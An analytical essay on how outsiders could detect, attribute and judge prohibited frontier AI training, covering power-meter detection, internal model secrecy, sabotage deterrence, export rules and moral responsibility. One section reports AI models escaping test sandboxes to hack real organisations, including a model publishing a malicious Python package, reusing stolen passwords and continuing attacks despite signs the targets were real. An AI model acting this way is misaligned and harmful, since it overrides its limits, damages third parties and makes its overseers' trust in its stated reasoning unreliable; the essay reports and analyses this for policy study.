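A satellite image does not show whether a data center is training a model or answering customers' questions. The same chips, power supply and cooling serve both purposes, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. One site can do both at once or divide its chips among several tenants. After construction ends, the most visible activity from above may be cars in the parking lot. A heat-sensing satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish details 3.5 metres across, which may be enough to show that a site is running, but chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering questions.

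Close measurement of a data center's electricity use can help detect a training run. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Customers' requests arrive irregularly and produce no such steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether a meter on the site's power supply could pick up this rhythm. With five minutes of data, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, and it wrongly flagged 1% of cases with no training run.

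As with the false records in Sydney, even a small error rate matters when violations are rare. If one of a hundred sites were secretly training a model, a single reading at each would probably catch it but would also flag about one innocent site. Longer observation should reduce the errors. Access is the larger difficulty, because someone has to attach the meter to the site's supply, which normally requires the owner's consent or an inspection agreement.

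Without such access, outsiders depend on what the company tells them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks. The largest planned run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

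There is no particular reason to doubt the announcement, but outsiders would have found it very hard to check. An observer would have had to distinguish reinforcement learning from other kinds of training, and a large run from several small ones, in buildings that mostly belong to other companies. If OpenAI had quietly restarted the big run after a week, the buildings would have looked the same. A promise to pause therefore gives outsiders a clear rule for judging a company, but no way to know whether the company has kept it.

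### Unreleased models and unpublished methods

Companies use their newest models internally before the public hears of them. Before release, they need time to train a model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it for customers. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It does not explain how it got that figure. The delay can be longer for a particular model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

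How much a two-month lead matters depends on the speed of progress. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this point about what employees know and outsiders do not. If AI made research ten times faster, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. Outsiders would then be judging the company by a model far weaker than the one it was using.

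Internal models also affect later AI development. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that when companies use their best systems to speed up AI research, the pace of public progress depends on choices that nobody outside can examine. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development. The paper describes the public and policymakers as poorly equipped to judge the risks of such use. A Californian law requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks companies to explain how they use their models in developing others. Neither specifies exactly what a company must reveal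 about its internal models.

The American government may know little more than the public. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for agencies to test powerful models before release. According to the America First Policy Institute, the system covers models that companies plan to provide to outsiders, so a company could keep a dangerous model to itself without entering it. The institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, so the government cannot see its progress.

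Some information gets out because companies want customers and investors, employees leak, and many researchers like to boast. Anthropic, for example, published test results for Mythos before releasing it, including a large improvement in its ability to hack computer systems. But companies choose when to disclose such results, and some researchers expect less openness as models improve. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, but the participants know the industry from the inside.

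Such secrecy would make denial easy. If a rule prohibited models above some level of ability, a company that had trained one could deny it, and outsiders could seldom prove otherwise before the model's release. The kind of physical evidence that defeated denials in Morse and Pratt's experiment would be on the company's own computers.

New training methods are even harder to see, because researchers can test many of them on very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind them. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers have to test the promising ones with more chips, which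 makes the work easier to notice.

Stigma might restrain some of this research even where nobody could detect it. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI. If an agreement made certain research illegal, Scher expects the work to become disreputable and total effort to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. Scher acknowledges that this is a guess, but the mechanism is plausible. Many scientists would refuse to do work that their colleagues considered shameful, even in secret. The restraint would weaken if AI systems took over most of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people, and so fewer could refuse to take part or tell others about it.

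### Can rivals rely on watching each other?

Poor visibility is more dangerous when governments plan to use force. Deterrence by sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja defend under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", can work only if the United States and China each know roughly how far the other's AI development has progressed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither country can know this reliably enough.

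Arnold worries about two kinds of error. In a false positive, American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing ahead and sabotage its data centers, when China was preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American spies might overlook a powerful new type of model, and China would reach superintelligence first. Better information reduces both kinds of error, while making the standard of proof stricter or looser reduces one kind but increases the other.

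One of Arnold's four objections is that chips and data centers are a poor guide to progress. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had spent much less than American companies typically spent on frontier models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Counting DeepSeek's chips had not shown how well it was using them. This only partly supports Arnold. DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, so rivals learned of its progress as soon as the model came out. If a government kept such a model secret, its rivals would remain unaware of it for much longer.

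Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts too fast for observers to follow. The largest AI data centers take nearly two years to build, which gives other countries plenty of warning, but a breakthrough inside an existing data center might give them none. A government that feared such a breakthrough would have to choose between waiting for better intelligence and attacking on what it had. Its rival would know this and might decide to strike first, so even a false rumour of a breakthrough could be dangerous.

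The work is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and doubts that any intelligence service can follow them all. He thinks China can monitor American laboratories more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because American laboratories have lax security, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that faces few restrictions on domestic surveillance. The number of places to watch seems to be less of an obstacle to detecting very large training runs, since five companies own most of the chips, than to detecting new ideas, which may come from a small team.

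The remaining objection is that a government cannot easily tell whether a spy came to monitor its project or to copy it, because documents that show how far the project has advanced may also contain its methods. Each side would therefore have reason to tighten security and spread false information about its progress. Better observation could thus make the other side more secretive and more hostile.

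In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without a plan for deterrence. Governments would still spy on each other, misjudge what they found and feel tempted to attack early. They think the proposal reduces the danger by adding talks, verification and a series of milder measures before serious sabotage.

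They also think that large projects are more visible than Arnold suggests. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers that give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Security at most laboratories is also weak enough for capable states to read their secrets. If a country protected its projects against sabotage and rejected every demand for transparency, other countries could take this as confirmation of hostile intent.

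Arnold asks whether threats of sabotage can work when rival projects are this hard to see. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that dropping their plan would not make the projects easier to see, but they do not answer Arnold's question by blaming the race. If governments came to accept sabotage before they had reliable verification, the plan could lead to more mistaken attacks. Treating secrecy as a sign of hostile intent is also risky, because a company with entirely commercial plans has good reasons to guard its models against thieves and hide its methods from foreign inspectors.

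Governments could make more mistakes safely if they relied on stigma rather than sabotage, because a wrongly accused company can let outsiders in and clear its name, whereas nobody can undo an attack on a data center. But stigma requires evidence that convinces many others, while a government considering sabotage needs to convince only itself. Anyone can buy and publish satellite images of a building. A document stolen from a laboratory may be much better evidence of a violation, but publishing it could expose the spy who obtained it. If the accusing government kept the document secret, it would have to ask others to take its word, as Washington first did over the alleged Chinese nuclear test at Lop Nur.

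## Who is responsible when many firms and states are involved?

Even if investigators proved that a prohibited training run took place in a particular data center, they would still have to decide whom to condemn. The building's owner might never have seen its tenant's code, the tenant might be a subsidiary of a company in another country, and the government that approved the building might have known nothing about either.

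Technical attribution uses evidence such as login records, payments and network traffic to establish who ran the computation. Legal attribution determines whose act it was under a particular body of law. Moral blame depends on what each participant knew, intended and could have prevented, and stigma follows moral blame even when the technical or legal finding identifies someone else. If a lorry driver tips chemical waste into a river at night, a camera may identify the driver, while the law treats the dumping as an act of the haulage firm that employs him. The people downstream may blame the factory owner most, because he paid so little for disposal that he must have guessed where the waste would go.

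### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge people individually. He held officials responsible if they helped to cause the outcome and did not act under compulsion or out of unavoidable ignorance. He did not accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same. Blaming whoever is in charge is simpler, but leaders inherit policies and often don't know what their subordinates are doing. Blaming the whole organisation lets the worst offenders hide among their colleagues and is unfair to those who objected.

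This test works fairly well inside a single AI company, where investigators can read emails to find out who knew what. It is harder to apply to several companies, because each can arrange not to know what the others are doing. A cloud company that promises its customers confidentiality has a commercial reason not to know how they use its computers, and not knowing also protects it from blame.

### How delegation shifts punishment

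*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people can escape punishment by letting someone else make a decision. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, or take nine, give nine to the second player and leave one each for the other two. The first player could also hand the decision to the second, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two players, chosen at random, could then give up one point to take up to seven points from the others. In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split.

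| What happened | Points the first player lost | Points the second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, and the second chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated, and the second chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| First player delegated to the die, which chose the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |

First players who delegated received about two-thirds less punishment for the same unfair result. Delegating also had the highest expected earnings, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. The share of first players who delegated was 56% when punishment was possible and 17% when it was not. Bartling and Fischbacher also had some groups play ten rounds to see whether punishers would learn to blame the person who had delegated. The punishers did not, and delegation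 became more common.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicted punishment better than the outcome or the player's intentions did. Each person's share is how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome, divided by the total rise. Suppose outsiders initially put the chance of a prohibited training run at 10%. The sale of the chips raises it to 15%, the lease of a data center raises it to 40%, and the developer's decision to start raises it to 100%. The total rise is 90 percentage points, so the chip maker bears about 6% of the responsibility, the data center's owner 28% and the developer 67%.

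The measure assigns the chip maker very little blame because most chip buyers have other plans, even though nobody could have trained the model without its chips. It may also understate the responsibility of people who delegate. Given the choices the Zurich students made, the chance of an unfair split was 39% before the first player moved and 40% after that player delegated. So the measure would assign the first player only about 2% of the responsibility, but a quarter of the points that punishers deducted came from that player. The punishers may have expected second players to be greedier than they were, or disliked the evasion itself.

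Delegation can reduce punishment even when the intermediary has no choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Lucas Coffman in which one player could take money from an intermediary who was supposed to share it with someone else. Onlookers punished that player less than one who simply kept the money, even when the intermediary had nothing left to share. A developer that worked through a shell company might also be punished less. But the stakes in these games were small, and nobody investigated the intermediaries, as journalists and prosecutors might investigate a shell company.

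### One training run, six kinds of participant

If a developer in one country rents 50,000 chips in another for a prohibited training run, everyone involved contributes to the violation and has an excuse.

| Participant | Contribution | Likely excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sells the processors | It sold them to a cloud company for general use |
| Cloud owner | Supplies the building, power and chips | Its contract prevents it from inspecting a tenant's work |
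| Developer | Chooses the model, the methods and the purpose | It was building a commercial product |
| Investors | Pay for the run before it earns anything | They own a small share and do not manage the company |
| Customers | Provide the revenue that attracts investors | No single customer makes a difference |
| Host state | Permits the site and connects it to the grid | The company is private and broke no local law |

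The developer is the obvious target, since it alone decided what to train and why. The cloud owner has less of an excuse than it seems, because even without reading the tenant's code, it can tell that one customer has kept 50,000 chips working together for two months, which is unusual for anything except training. An investor with a board seat may know as much about the training run as the developer's managers, while a pension fund that holds the shares through an index fund knows nothing about it.

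The participants who deserve the most blame are not always the ones who could most easily have prevented the run. A chip maker may know little about its customers' plans, but so few companies make advanced chips that its refusal to sell would be hard to get around. Customers have a great deal of influence, but only when they act together. Legislators can therefore place duties on the companies best able to prevent a violation, whether or not anyone would stigmatize them.

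### Chinese laboratories and chips abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But a Chinese laboratory can send its code and data to a data center in another country and download the finished model, so the chips never enter China. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing capacity.

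American officials had already dealt with one version of this problem. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the recipient is. Guidance from May 2026 restated the requirement (Greenberg Traurig). The question at the time was whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's best chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). A laboratory that rents chips from a foreign owner is a different case, because it never receives them.

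A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 units each, reach it. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, they would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A site of that size is far too small for satellites to find reliably, so enforcement will depend mostly on company records.

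The rule makes it harder for suppliers to shift responsibility to one another. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by failing to ask who the tenant will be. The rule also applies if a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory. It adds up the capacity of linked data centers. Companies that already provide enough capacity to Chinese customers to fall under the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

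Whether a supplier needs a licence to rent out chips depends on who the customer is, not on what the customer is training. The supplier needs one to serve a Chinese company that wants to forecast the weather, but not to serve an American company, whatever its goal. The American export control agency, BIS (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of past remote access to chips contestable. If specialist lawyers disagree about whether such rentals were already prohibited, most other governments are unlikely to treat them as disgraceful.

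The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Washington says it imposed the requirement because chips might be diverted. The five countries therefore face restrictions because of what companies might do on their territory, although nobody has shown that their governments ordered or approved any diversion.

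### When a company's act counts as a state's

International law normally separates a private company's conduct from that of its government, even when the government owns shares. The standard summary is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a company's act counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental powers, as a private prison operator does, or if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state also becomes responsible for an act if it later adopts the act as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for militants' continuing occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, because Iranian leaders had endorsed it.

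State control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that American officials had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, an AI company's training run would not be attributed to a state that only provided cheap electricity and subsidised chips, but it probably would be if the state had ordered the company to train that particular model.

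States also have a separate duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other countries from their own territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. A state can also breach this duty when the harm comes from a company it neither owns nor controls. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for a privately owned smelter whose fumes had damaged land in the American state of Washington.

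*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) reproduces cybersecurity researcher Jason Healey's scale of ten degrees of state involvement in a cyber operation. The table applies six of them to AI laboratories and adds the probable legal result, assuming a binding rule prohibited the run.

| Degree of involvement | Example | Would the state be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| State-executed | A defence ministry trains the model itself | Yes, for its own act |
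| State-ordered | The government instructs a private laboratory to train it | Yes, for its own act |
| State-shaped | The laboratory runs the project with some government support | Not for the run itself, without proof of control |
| State-encouraged | The government promotes such projects as a matter of policy | Not for the run itself, without proof of instructions or control |
| State-ignored | The government knows of the run and refuses to act | Possibly, for a lack of due diligence |
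| State-prohibited but inadequate | The government tries to stop the run and fails | Probably not, if it made a reasonable effort |

Large AI projects are most likely to fall in the middle of this scale. The American and Chinese governments both promote their AI industries and help them get electricity and land, but the companies choose most of their own research. A court might therefore find that a government was not responsible for a training run it had spent years encouraging. Moral blame need not follow the law, and rival governments would probably not wait for proof of effective control before blaming that government.

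The duty of due diligence would fill only part of the gap. It requires states only to try to prevent harm, and governments disagree about how far it applies to computers. In 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Britain has since said that state practice does not yet support a binding rule. Training a model also causes no direct harm abroad. If an AI system attacked a foreign hospital, its host state might be responsible for failing to prevent the attack, but without a new treaty the training run that produced the system would breach no international obligation.

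### Why naming a culprit is a political choice

Governments have become much better at tracing cyberattacks, often with help from private companies. Egloff and Smeets argue that the harder question now is when to name the attacker publicly. A government may want to show which conduct it considers unacceptable, prepare for sanctions, warn potential victims, bring allies together, or win a bigger budget for its intelligence agencies. These aims can conflict, and accusations can do harm, so naming attackers more often is not always better.

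An accusation can put sources at risk because it may reveal how investigators watched the attacker, which can then change its methods. Relations between the two governments also matter. Egloff and Smeets note that allies hack one another all the time, mostly for espionage, but Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, observes that states typically attribute operations to their adversaries. Willingness to accuse also varies widely among governments on the same side. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compared 164 official attributions and found that 109 came from the United States, 32 from Germany, 17 from Australia and 6 from Japan.

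Publicly naming an attacker does not always shame it. Egloff and Smeets give the example of Islamic State briefly blocking British government websites. A public accusation would not embarrass the group and might make it look more dangerous than it was. They argue that exposure hurts actors who want others to see them as law-abiding, but may help those who want a reputation for defying the rules. They also cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public disclosures did not deter further attacks but did interrupt the groups' work.

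Governments would probably be just as selective about AI. The US government would have good reason to publicize evidence against a Chinese laboratory, and much less reason to expose an American company whose models its own army used. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) suggests addressing this problem in cyberspace with many attributors, including companies and research groups, and a clear standard of evidence. She thinks a single international body should add to this system rather than replace it. Researchers who already map data centers could serve as attributors for AI, but they would need access to company records to show who had trained which models.

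### AI models that broke into real systems

Several AI companies acknowledged their own role in break-ins in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, on 30 July, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed intrusions too, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

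An outside firm, Irregular, built Anthropic's tests. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, they did. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the model Opus 4.7 attacked that website. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used passwords from that system to get further into the company's network.

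The victims did not raise the alarm, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the attacks. A fourth intrusion, from January, was discovered only in August, when Anthropic was collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Whether outsiders learned about these events therefore depended almost entirely on the companies' records and their willingness to publish. Because the companies admitted to the intrusions, nobody then needed to work out which firm's model was responsible.

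Blame was harder to settle. Irregular had built the environment, Anthropic had neither checked that it was sealed nor monitored the tests live, and the organisations had weak passwords and other basic security flaws. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. But it also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers want. In its view, the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise.

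In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and its reasoning biased, and that they had relied too heavily on what it said it believed. This moved part of the blame from a badly configured test to behaviour that Anthropic's training had failed to prevent. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called the report one of the year's more uncomfortable self-assessments by an AI company, but traced all four incidents to the partner's mistake.

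No human intended the intrusions, and onlookers cannot usefully shame a model. The closest parallel in the Zurich experiment is the first player who let a die decide. That player lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly in the same version. If people judge AI companies similarly, saying "the model did it" would reduce their blame but not remove it. But the students who used the die knowingly accepted a 40% risk to others, while Anthropic thought its tests were sealed. Its fault was carelessness, which people usually condemn less than malice unless it continues after a warning. A company that had acted on purpose could also use this excuse, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether it ordered an intrusion or caused one by accident.

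After Anthropic's disclosures, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* that the company was boasting of having hacked more victims than OpenAI. The difficulty is that admitting this kind of harm may impress some of a company's customers, since the ability to break into computers is also evidence of a powerful product.

Regulators have responded more slowly and more seriously. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, recounts a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin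 (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The reported plans concern only the two companies that disclosed their intrusions first. The Commission may have good reasons for this, such as the seriousness of the breaches. But if companies conclude that early disclosure leads to early investigation, the next one to find an intrusion that its victims have missed will have less reason to report it.

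### Five defendants or one

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

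Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit group, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping, in February, its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to people who want faster progress.

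A lawsuit against five companies fits the danger, which arises because all five are racing and none can end the race alone. A court order against all five would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. But a joint accusation is a weak source of stigma, because each company can reply that it is doing what its competitors do, and customers who want to avoid all five have few alternatives. The statement singles out Anthropic, which gives customers and employees one company to avoid and plenty of alternatives. It also invites the complaint that Anthropic's rivals are building the same technology and will gain from its embarrassment.

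Egloff and Smeets' argument about reputation may explain why critics might still single out Anthropic. The company presents itself as unusually careful, so a charge of recklessness contradicts its chosen image. The same charge might do little harm to a company that boasts of its speed. This could perversely discourage companies from making promises about safety, depending largely on whether critics condemn a company for making a promise or for breaking it.

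Anthropic's published position partly answers the main charge. In its September report on the intrusions, Anthropic said it supports slowing the development of the most capable models if companies do so together and others can verify it. That is consistent with refusing to pause alone, and it relies on competition as an excuse, which any of the five defendants could offer in court. Thompson would not have accepted this as a full defence, because a company that joins a dangerous race still contributes to it. But the position does identify what would have to change for Anthropic to lose that excuse.

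Investors did not seem to mind the statement. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time the next day, at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the company escaped stigma, because share prices reflect expected profits, and disreputable companies can be profitable, as tobacco firms have been for decades. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the statement. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. A loss of a few per cent from damaged reputation would be impossible to see among swings that large. Resignations, refused job offers and cancelled contracts would be better evidence, especially if Anthropic suffered more of them than its four co-defendants.

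## Is it a commercial product or a bid for dominance?

A company that admits to a very large training run can still say that it was only building a product. For an AI company, this will usually be at least partly true. The defence is an applicability challenge, the type that most reduced support for punishment in Morse and Pratt's experiment. Critics would have to show that the company wanted more than sales, or persuade people that a commercial motive is no excuse.

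### Mixed and changing purposes

One model can earn money, speed up its developer's research and strengthen a government, and the developer may want more than one of these. Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses. In November 2024 it announced that it had also put one on a top-secret network to help the American agency in charge of nuclear warheads study risks, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). People inside a company also want different things. Investors may care about revenue, researchers about discovery and founders about superintelligence, which several companies openly name as their goal.

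Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses look almost identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining software and data so closely that they would learn a country's military and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to keep publicising their breakthroughs, but warn that this visible commercial work could help hide military projects.

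It is easier to tell what a technology is for when governments keep its military and civilian uses separate. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both countries had moved their missiles to hardened underground silos in remote areas to survive an attack, while their space agencies kept using liquid-fuelled rockets, which could lift more, and kept them above ground. Vaynman and Volpe hope that leading states and companies will similarly agree to run military AI on separate hardware or give it a detectable marker. That might help with AI in drones and missiles, but it would do little to reveal a bid for superintelligence, because a developer that wanted to hide its purpose would leave the marker off.

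Motives can also change after training. Suppose a company trains a model in March to sell as a programming assistant. In September a foreign rival announces a breakthrough, and the company's government asks it to set the same model to work designing a successor. A rule about what the company intended in March would find no violation, and a rule about what it does in September would apply only once the dangerous model exists. The company may not even have known in March what the model could do. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that developers have trouble predicting a new model's abilities and can extend them considerably after the main training ends. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development.)

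### Does a commercial motive excuse a foreseen harm?

Critics who accept that the company wanted only profit can still argue that it knew of the danger and went ahead. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how people judge such cases by giving 78 visitors to a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said that he had helped the environment intentionally.

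Knobe repeated the test with 42 people and a military story, in which a lieutenant orders a squad up a hill and does not care what happens to the soldiers. When the order sent them into enemy fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it happened to take them out of enemy fire, 30% said he had done that intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 points of blame for the harm, but only 1.4 points of praise for the help. If people judged an AI company in the same way, they would blame it heavily for a danger it had ignored and give it little credit for a cure it had discovered while pursuing profit.

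The result has held up well in much larger samples. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people in many countries. The average rating on a seven-point scale of intentionality was 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the help, a somewhat wider gap than in the original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) put a shortened version to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. There, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. Managers were about five percentage points more likely than other people to call the harm intentional.

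The one notable exception is Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, which did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students. This was a weak test, because the students were split across sixteen scenarios, with only 26 per scenario. But in the German survey, first-generation immigrants were about ten points less likely than natives to call the harm intentional, and they blamed the chairman less. Reactions to a company's indifference may therefore vary between cultures, which matters for a norm that needs support around the world.

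People may still blame someone for a harm they accept was unintended. In Germany, the 110 people who said the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6, compared with 5.3 from those who thought the harm was intentional. A company that convinced the public it had only wanted profit might reduce its blame by a similar amount, but it would not escape blame altogether.

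Real developers have better excuses than the chairman. He knew the harm would happen, said he didn't care, and it happened. AI companies say they care a great deal, and the harm they risk is uncertain. The Model Penal Code, the basis for criminal law in many American states, distinguishes four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A bid for dominance involves purpose, and the chairman acted with knowledge. A developer that thought its model had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe and trained it anyway would be reckless, whatever it hoped to sell. The company leaders' warnings cited by the plaintiffs in the California lawsuit would make it hard to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. A commercial motive may therefore rebut the charge of seeking dominance without doing much to rebut the charge of recklessness, and a norm that condemned only bids for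 dominance would not cover the reckless company.

According to *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), people judge how wrong an act was mainly by what the person believed and wanted, but when they assign blame and punishment, they also consider whether the person caused harm. If two campers left fires burning in a dry wood, and one fire went out while the other destroyed a farm, most people would call both campers careless but punish the one whose fire destroyed the farm far more. A training run that has hurt nobody is like the fire that went out. Onlookers might agree that it was wrong and still hesitate to impose sanctions. With no damage to point to, the accusers' whole case would rest on what the developer believed and wanted.

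Intent matters less for acts that people regard as taboo. Young and Saxe (2011) confirm that intent strongly affects how people judge harm, and that people condemn even serious accidents less than deliberate injuries. But participants in their experiments were less forgiving of accidental incest than of accidental harm. A similar reaction may explain why useful purposes did so little to help the engineers who wanted to blast canals with nuclear charges. Few people regard training runs as taboo, so a developer's motives will count for more.

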